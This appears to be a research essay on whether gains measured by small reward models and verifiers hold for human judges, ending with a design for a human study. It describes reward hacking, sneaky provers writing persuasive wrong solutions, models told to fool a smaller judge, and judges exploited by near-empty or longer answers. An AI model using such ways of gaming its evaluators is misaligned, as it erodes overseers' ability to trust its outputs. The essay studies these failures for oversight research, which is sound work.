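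In this version, selection is harmful from the start, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the true score first rose and then fell. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models and took the large model's score as the true score.

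For best-of-n selection, the true gain followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the writer would normally produce, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and is gone by d = α ÷ β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could take more optimisation before the true score fell.

The researchers think the fall happens mostly because optimisation takes the answers outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

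Khan and colleagues' best-of-16 selection is fairly mild. Its d is about 1.35, compared with about 3.2 for selection from 60,000 drafts, the most Gao and colleagues tried. But Gao and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence about people, because their stand-in for people was a model with the same basic design as the proxies. Real people probably differ from a small reward model in more ways than a large reward model does.

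Optimisation can also exploit rare, very large errors. Suppose one draft in 100 contains something the small model greatly overrates. A set of 16 drafts has about a 15% chance of including such a draft, and a set of 256 has about a 92% chance. When a set includes one, the small model picks it almost regardless of how good the rest of the draft is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the proxy's error is independent of true quality and has much heavier tails than true quality does, then raising the score required for selection eventually leaves true quality no better than average, because an extremely high score almost certainly results from an extreme error. If the error has light enough tails and true quality has no upper limit, stronger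 selection keeps improving true quality.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores on ordinary model-written text looked light-tailed, and a search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none extreme enough to cause the problem. These results are mildly reassuring, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Optimising a proxy can also do a lot of harm without heavy tails.

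More training data should reduce a proxy's errors, but perhaps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran an experiment like Gao and colleagues', with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true gain each could produce.

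This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fit the data almost equally well, and both fit far better than M or √M. The study had no human judges, so it didn't test whether human labels would follow the same pattern.

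### Biases that researchers have measured in model judges

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges, involving length, position, confidence and trust in unverified quotes. They also had people judge some of the same debates, which allows a few direct comparisons between human and model judges.

To measure the preference for length, the researchers ran a small tournament with debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts gave the wordier debaters higher ratings. Some of this advantage could be deserved, because a longer argument has room for more evidence. But it made other results hard to interpret. For instance, debaters who revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but their arguments had also become much longer. The researchers didn't test whether people had the same preference.

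Swapping the order of the two answers often changed a model's verdict, most often for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict, it was still over 98% confident. The comparison with people is unclear because the paper describes their position bias as minimal in one place and as similar to GPT-4-Turbo's in another, though it reports a larger bias when people had to answer without any help.

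GPT-4-Turbo and people differed more clearly in their confidence. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, while people who judged debates were underconfident. When people read a finished debate, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Overconfidence matters for selection because Khan and colleagues' selector picked the draft with the highest estimated probability of being right, so a draft could win because the estimate was too high. People's confidence would be a poor predictor of when this happened.

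Weaker model judges were also less accurate in longer debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after two rounds, but GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high. A debater could exploit this by prolonging the argument, though people might also lose track of a long debate.

Newer judges still have some of these problems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, showing each pair in both orders. The answers in the easier set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the harder set all came from one capable model. The table shows how often a judge's two verdicts on the same pair conflicted.

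| Judge | Answers from different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The harder set resembles best-of-n selection, where a judge chooses among several drafts by the same writer. Judges were much less consistent on this set, although a wrong choice between two similar drafts also matters less. Having a judge write its criteria once per question, before comparing any answers, reduced the conflicts by 16%.

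Small models weren't always worse than large ones. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat. But consistency alone doesn't make a judge good, since one that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Some model judges accept answers with almost no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. A model can quickly learn to exploit this flaw during training because such answers are easy to produce. Few people would accept them, so the proxy's scores would rise a lot while human ratings stayed the same or fell.

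### A verifier can learn to recognise the writer

In the prover-verifier game, a verifier trained to spot wrong solutions may instead learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly right and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong, so if the two write in different styles, the verifier can score well by telling the styles apart.

Suppose 90% of the helpful prover's solutions are right and 90% of the sneaky prover's are wrong. A verifier that can always tell which prover wrote a solution could accept all the helpful ones, reject all the sneaky ones, and be right 90% of the time without checking any arithmetic. But it would also accept every honest mistake by the helpful prover. Nearly all the wrong solutions in the main human campaign were honest mistakes, so this verifier would have been useless for the task people had to do.

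Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to identify which of the two provers had written a text. By the last round of the main run, it could no longer do so reliably. Under Correctness-Gated Convincingness, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout, which supports the researchers' suspicion that style misled the verifier in that setup.

The best-of-n test is some evidence that the verifiers from the main run learned more than style. All the solutions in that test came from the helpful prover, so the improvement over the rounds couldn't have come from recognising which prover wrote a solution.

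Style could mislead a verifier in other training set-ups too. If a developer collects good answers from one source and bad answers from another, a small verifier may learn to tell the sources apart by style. A writer trained against that verifier would then learn to imitate the good source's style. People might find that style pleasant, but it wouldn't help them find errors.

### Do several models catch what one misses?

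Averaging the scores of several small models reduces the errors specific to each model but not the errors they all share. In the earlier calculation, suppose each model on a panel has s = 2, and the proxy-only parts of any two models' scores have a correlation of r. The average score of k models then has an error variance of 4 × (r + (1 − r) ÷ k).

| Panel | Error variance | Share that reaches people | Human gain, best of 16 |
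|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 4 | 20% | 0.79 |
| Four models, unrelated errors | 1 | 50% | 1.25 |
| Four models, correlation of 0.5 | 2.5 | 29% | 0.94 |
| Unlimited models, correlation of 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 1.02 |

A panel of four models with unrelated errors does better than a panel of any size whose members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. A panel's value therefore depends mostly on how different its members' mistakes are.

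Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of similarity. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

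One study compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer keys might explain some of it, because very good models would tend to give the same right answer and be marked wrong together. The study did not test whether people make the same mistakes as the models.

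In another experiment, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the effect was stronger for smaller judges. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

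A likely reason is that a judge can't catch a mistake it would make itself. If a prover and verifier come from the same family, the prover's honest mistakes may be the ones the verifier is most likely to accept. But these are correlations, and the judges had only their own knowledge to rely on. When Khan and colleagues' judges had quotes from the story, they showed no clear sign of favouring debaters built on the same model as themselves.

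Using a different kind of model can help with training as well as judging. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion. The larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the smaller models' mistakes, but the correlation between improvement and similarity of mistakes weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

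Real panels have so far given modest improvements. When Feng and colleagues combined three strong judges, the panel gave conflicting verdicts on similar answers 24.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the best single judge. With three weaker judges, the rate fell from 41.5% to 40.0%. The improvement was larger on the easier set, up to 13%. These figures only cover conflicting verdicts, so a panel might reduce other errors by more or less.

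Asking the same model several times helps even less when its errors are systematic. Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy rose by 4 points in debate but fell slightly in consultancy, where the judge tended to make the same mistake each time.

### People have blind spots that a model may not share

Human evaluators also make mistakes, and a small model can sometimes catch what they miss. It processes a long solution to the end, while a contractor with 45 seconds may not. In Feng and colleagues' harder set, people's verdicts on the two orders of a pair conflicted more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though people took an average of more than 10 minutes per comparison. That rate probably overstates how often one person would contradict themselves, because different people judged the two orders and may have disagreed.

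Optimising for human approval can exploit people's blind spots, as optimising for a small model exploits the model's. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, approval rose while correctness barely changed, though bugs probably inflated the result.

The same researchers also trained models directly on correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training didn't reward good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and people often chose "unsure". Approval was therefore a poor measure of both kinds of training, since it had risen under the other kind even though the programs hadn't improved.

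Even if gains transfer poorly, developers have a reason to use small models alongside human evaluators. If the two tend to miss different errors, a wrong solution has to get past both. This benefit disappears if the developer trains the model that writes solutions only against the small model and assumes that the small model's approval predicts a person's.

### What retraining the verifier can fix

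A developer can find a verifier's weaknesses by attacking it, then retrain it on the attacks that worked. The prover-verifier game does this every round, and new attackers generally needed more training to fool later verifiers. This is good evidence that retraining removes some weaknesses, at least those that reinforcement learning can find.

Gao and colleagues' analysis suggests which weaknesses will remain. They considered a process that retrains the proxy k times at equal intervals during reinforcement learning. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, the final true score is

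R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining the proxy over k rounds adds βd log k, because it corrects the proxy before the outputs have moved too far from what it learned on. The α term, where the loss from independent noise appears, doesn't change. Each extra round also adds less, so going from one round to five adds 1.61βd, but going from five to ten adds 0.69βd. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and its assumptions may not hold. Retraining on well-chosen examples could also reduce the noise.

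Retraining can also fail if the new examples teach the verifier to recognise style instead of errors, as may have happened under Correctness-Gated Convincingness.

Even when retraining works, it corrects only the verifier's wrong verdicts. If the prover writes correct solutions in a repetitive format that suits the verifier but tires people, accepting them is correct, so retraining has nothing to fix. A verifier could therefore become very hard to fool while the text it rewards remained hard for people to check. That may have happened in the approval-only pilot, where people showed no significant improvement.

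## What study would show whether a proxy gain holds for people?

Researchers could measure transfer directly by having people and a fixed small model judge the same outputs at several stages of optimisation. The prover-verifier experiment came close, but its verifiers changed from round to round along with the solutions. A better study would keep all the judges the same and change only the text. This design would suit any task with known answers, such as maths problems.

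### Solutions from five stages of training

The researchers would collect solutions from the starting model and at least four later stages of training. Two stages aren't enough, because people's accuracy can rise and then fall while the small model's keeps rising. The figures in this table are invented.

| Stage | Small model's accuracy | People's accuracy | Transfer ratio since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
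| Start | 60% | 75% | – |
| 1 | 68% | 79% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 74% | 81% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 78% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

A study of only the first and last stages would find a ratio of 0.10 and suggest that the training hardly helped people. Results from all five stages show that people gained 6 points by stage 2 and then lost 4 of them, so stopping after stage 2 would have been better.

The researchers should also repeat the whole training at least three times with different random seeds, to see how much the results vary between runs.

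At each stage, half the solutions should be correct. The other half should include honest mistakes and errors written to persuade. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) produced persuasive errors by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer to a science question and telling it to defend a wrong one. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, though a difference that small could be chance. In a study of transfer, the model that writes the solutions should write some errors to fool the small model and others to fool a person in a hurry, since the same errors may not work on both.

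The researchers should leave out solutions that reach the right answer through faulty working, since people could rightly reject them.

### Readers and controls

The small model used in training would judge every solution, using an acceptance threshold that the researchers had already set on other solutions. Small models from several other families would also judge every solution, as would people given either 45 seconds or five minutes for each.

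Checking a gain with one model from another family isn't enough to show that it holds for people. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), six models judged translations from English into formal logic. The judge that agreed most with human experts rated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-5.4 about equally, while the average over all six judges put the Qwen model slightly but significantly ahead. A good translator wasn't necessarily a good judge. GPT-5.4 was the best translator in one of the comparisons, but its agreement with the experts was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

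Each comparison in the study tests a different explanation for a gain:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training proxy and unrelated small models | The gain depends on one model family | Only the training proxy improves |
| Original and paraphrased solutions | The small model relies on exact wording | Its gain disappears after paraphrasing |
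| Trained solutions and plain rewrites | Tidier text alone explains the human gain | People gain as much from the plain rewrites |
| 45 seconds and five minutes | The new text mainly saves time | People gain only under the short limit |

For the paraphrase test, a model from another family would reword each solution from the first and last stages but keep every step, number and error. Both stages should be paraphrased because a paraphraser may make any text tidier. The researchers would then compare the gain between the two paraphrased sets with the original gain. Paraphrasing keeps the steps in the same order, so the test can't show whether the small model relies on that order. If people's gain also disappears, the original wording may have been helping them too, or the paraphraser may have written badly.

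Tests like this would also be useful for oversight more generally. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that small changes in an oversight method's inputs must not drastically change its results, and asks for experiments with people to test this.

For the plain rewrites, a model never trained against a verifier would rewrite the starting model's solutions as clearly as it could. If these rewrites helped people as much as the trained model's solutions did, a developer could get the same benefit by instructing a model to rewrite solutions clearly. In both controls, someone would need to check a sample of the rewrites for errors fixed or introduced.

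### Running the sessions

Each person would see solutions from every stage in random order, without knowing which stage each came from. No one would see two solutions to the same problem or get feedback. Random order avoids the flaw in the 2024 pilot, whose contractors judged the rounds in sequence.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) similarly recommends that studies with model judges hide the experimental condition from the judge, use different model families to write and to judge, and check the judge against a human sample. It also recommends reporting sensitivity (here, the share of correct solutions accepted) and specificity (the share of wrong ones rejected).

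Zhang and colleagues give another reason to report those two rates separately. In their theory, a person accepts a claim only after it passes enough small checks. Extra checks catch more false claims, but each one is another chance for the person to reject a true claim by mistake. In their matrix multiplication example, which assumes certain rates of human error, replacing one full check with five small ones lowers the maximum chance of accepting a wrong product from 6.2% to 3.3%, but it also lowers the minimum chance of accepting a right one from 93.8% to 91.1%.

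They propose a human study to test this, with three conditions. People would review a whole claim at once, make small checks using a fixed set of evidence, or make the same checks with evidence supplied on request. The study would not measure transfer, because it has no proxy to compare with people, but several parts of its design would be useful here:

- Every condition has the same total time budget, including time spent deciding what to check.
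- The researchers assign people at random within groups of similar expertise.
- They record what each person checked, which would show whether people missed an error because they never reached it or because they misjudged it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, adds that researchers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

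Even if a gain holds for people, it may not make them useful as overseers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple ways of helping people judge answers from GPT-4 when those people knew the model was usually right. The researchers found no overall advantage and recommend checking whether any oversight method does better than trusting the model.

Suppose people accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. In a study where half the solutions are wrong, they would judge 80% of them correctly. If the model were right 90% of the time, they would score 88%, while someone who accepted everything would score 90%. They would still catch 70% of the errors, which may well justify rejecting some correct solutions. But UK AISI warns that people may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they review is fine, so they might catch fewer errors in practice.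 Researchers could test this by having a separate group judge solutions that were almost all correct.

### How many judgments would it take?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in people's accuracy from 75% to 80%. With an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent judgments they need in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

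Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more careful than others. If each person gives m judgments in one condition, and the correctness of any two judgments by the same person has correlation ρ, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. Each condition then needs about 3,200 judgments, or 80 people.

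Showing everyone all the conditions removes most of the need for extra judgments. A careful person then raises the accuracy of every condition, so the effect cancels when the researchers compare them. If everyone benefits equally from the change in text, the factor falls to 1 − ρ, or 0.95, and each condition needs about 1,040 judgments. The factor would be higher if some people benefited much more than others.

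Five stages, two paraphrased sets and one set of plain rewrites make eight conditions. For each time limit, the study would need about 210 people if everyone saw all eight, or about 640 if each person saw only one. Both time limits together would take around 16,600 judgments, only slightly more than the 15,983 in Kirchner and colleagues' main campaign.

Published studies differ widely in how many judgments they ask of each person. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate so that one debate couldn't influence the next, but this requires a new person for every judgment. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 people evaluated 620 answers each, which took about 60 hours per person. Forty short judgments per person are a reasonable compromise.

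Having everyone see all the conditions also limits the damage from excluding unreliable participants, because each exclusion removes some judgments from every condition. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), each person saw one condition, and the researchers had to exclude far more people who worked without AI support than people who had it. They abandoned fully random assignment partway through because it would have become too expensive and unbalanced.

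Several judgments of the same solution aren't independent either. If ten people judge each solution and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, the number of judgments needed nearly triples. It is better to use many solutions and show each to only one or two people. The analysis should also allow for differences among people and among problems, as *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) did for people and questions.

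Some of the study's questions need larger samples. If people's acceptance of wrong solutions fell from 40% to 35%, detecting the change would take about 1,470 judgments of wrong solutions per condition, or about 2,900 in all. Showing that people gain 5 points more with 45 seconds than with five minutes would take about twice as many judgments per condition as detecting a single 5-point gain. The same is true of comparing people's gains before and after paraphrasing, though extra judgments from model readers are easy to collect.

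A pilot can help replace these assumed correlations with real ones. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a pilot of 57 people to simulate studies of different sizes and found that 300 people would be enough. The simulations used effect sizes the researchers considered plausible rather than the pilot's estimates, which is sensible because small pilots estimate effects poorly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes items on how researchers chose their sample size and which analyses they planned in advance. With eight conditions and several kinds of reader, some comparison will probably look significant by chance, so the researchers should name the main comparison beforehand.

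### Estimating the ratio

The researchers could calculate an interval for the transfer ratio by bootstrapping. They would draw people and problems at random from their data, with replacement, and recalculate both gains and the ratio. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios would form the interval. Each draw should use the same problems for people and models, since a hard problem may affect both. If there are enough training runs, they should resample those too.

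Suppose people gain 5 points and the small model gains 20, so the ratio of the human gain to the proxy gain is 0.25. With 1,040 judgments per condition, the interval for the human gain runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. Even if the researchers know the proxy gain almost exactly, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.08 to 0.42, so a study of this size gives only a rough estimate. If the proxy gain might be close to zero, it's better to report the two gains separately.

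If people had gained 3 points instead, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 6.5. The result would not be significant, but it would not be evidence of no transfer either, because it would be compatible with people getting nearly a third of the small model's gain. The same caution applies to the 2024 pilot's approval-only result and to the near-tie between Khan and colleagues' two lower-rated debaters.

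To argue that there is no useful transfer, researchers should choose in advance the smallest human gain that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the human gain lies below it. Ruling out a small gain takes much more data than detecting a moderate one. If the smallest gain that matters is 2 points and the true gain is zero, they would need about 7,400 independent judgments per condition for an 80% chance of showing this.

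### Cost, and using people to correct the small model

Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) received $10 for about 11 minutes. At that rate, 210 people who each spent 40 minutes on the short-limit version would cost about $8,000. The five-minute version could take each person three and a half hours and cost up to $40,000 in total. These figures leave out staff time, platform fees and replacements for excluded participants, but they are small compared with the cost of training a large model. Experts would cost more. At the $500 an hour that some oncologists charge, the five-minute version would cost about $370,000.

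A cheaper approach is to have the small model judge many solutions and people judge only some, then use the human verdicts to correct the model's. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed a general method for this that gives valid confidence intervals however bad the model's predictions are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapted the method to comparing two systems and tested it on machine translation.

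For each problem, let H be the change in people's correctness between the old and new solutions, and P the change in the small model's. The estimated human gain is

λ × (average P on problems only the model judged) + average of (H − λP) on problems both judged

where λ sets how much weight the model gets. Suppose the model gains 20 points on 10,000 problems that people never see. On 500 other problems, the model gains 21 points and people gain 6. With λ = 1, the estimate is 20 + (6 − 21) = 5 points. With λ = 0, it is 6 points, the result from people alone.

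Both estimates are unbiased, but a good choice of λ improves precision. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, because giving full weight to a poor model can make the estimate less precise than using the human verdicts alone.

If the model judges far more problems than people do, the share of human judgments saved is about the square of the correlation between H and P across problems. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, and 0.3 saves 9%. These savings are halved if the number of problems judged only by the model equals the number judged by people. A single hurried person's verdict is noisy, so the correlation may well be low. High agreement between people and the model on ordinary solutions doesn't guarantee a large saving, because H and P measure how judgments change when the text changes.

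The method also assumes that the problems people judge are a random sample of the same kind as the rest, so researchers can't give people only the short or easy ones. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that the model must also be independent of the data used for the correction, which rules out training it on those human verdicts. The usual intervals rely on reasonably large samples. Gao, Sicilia and Shi offer a test for smaller ones, but it requires the differences to be symmetric around their average.

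Random sampling is especially important when the writer is optimised against the small model, because the model's errors change as the writer learns to score well. Human verdicts on stage 1 solutions therefore can't correct the model's scores at stage 4. Researchers would need new human judgments at every stage they wanted to measure, and separate ones for each time limit.
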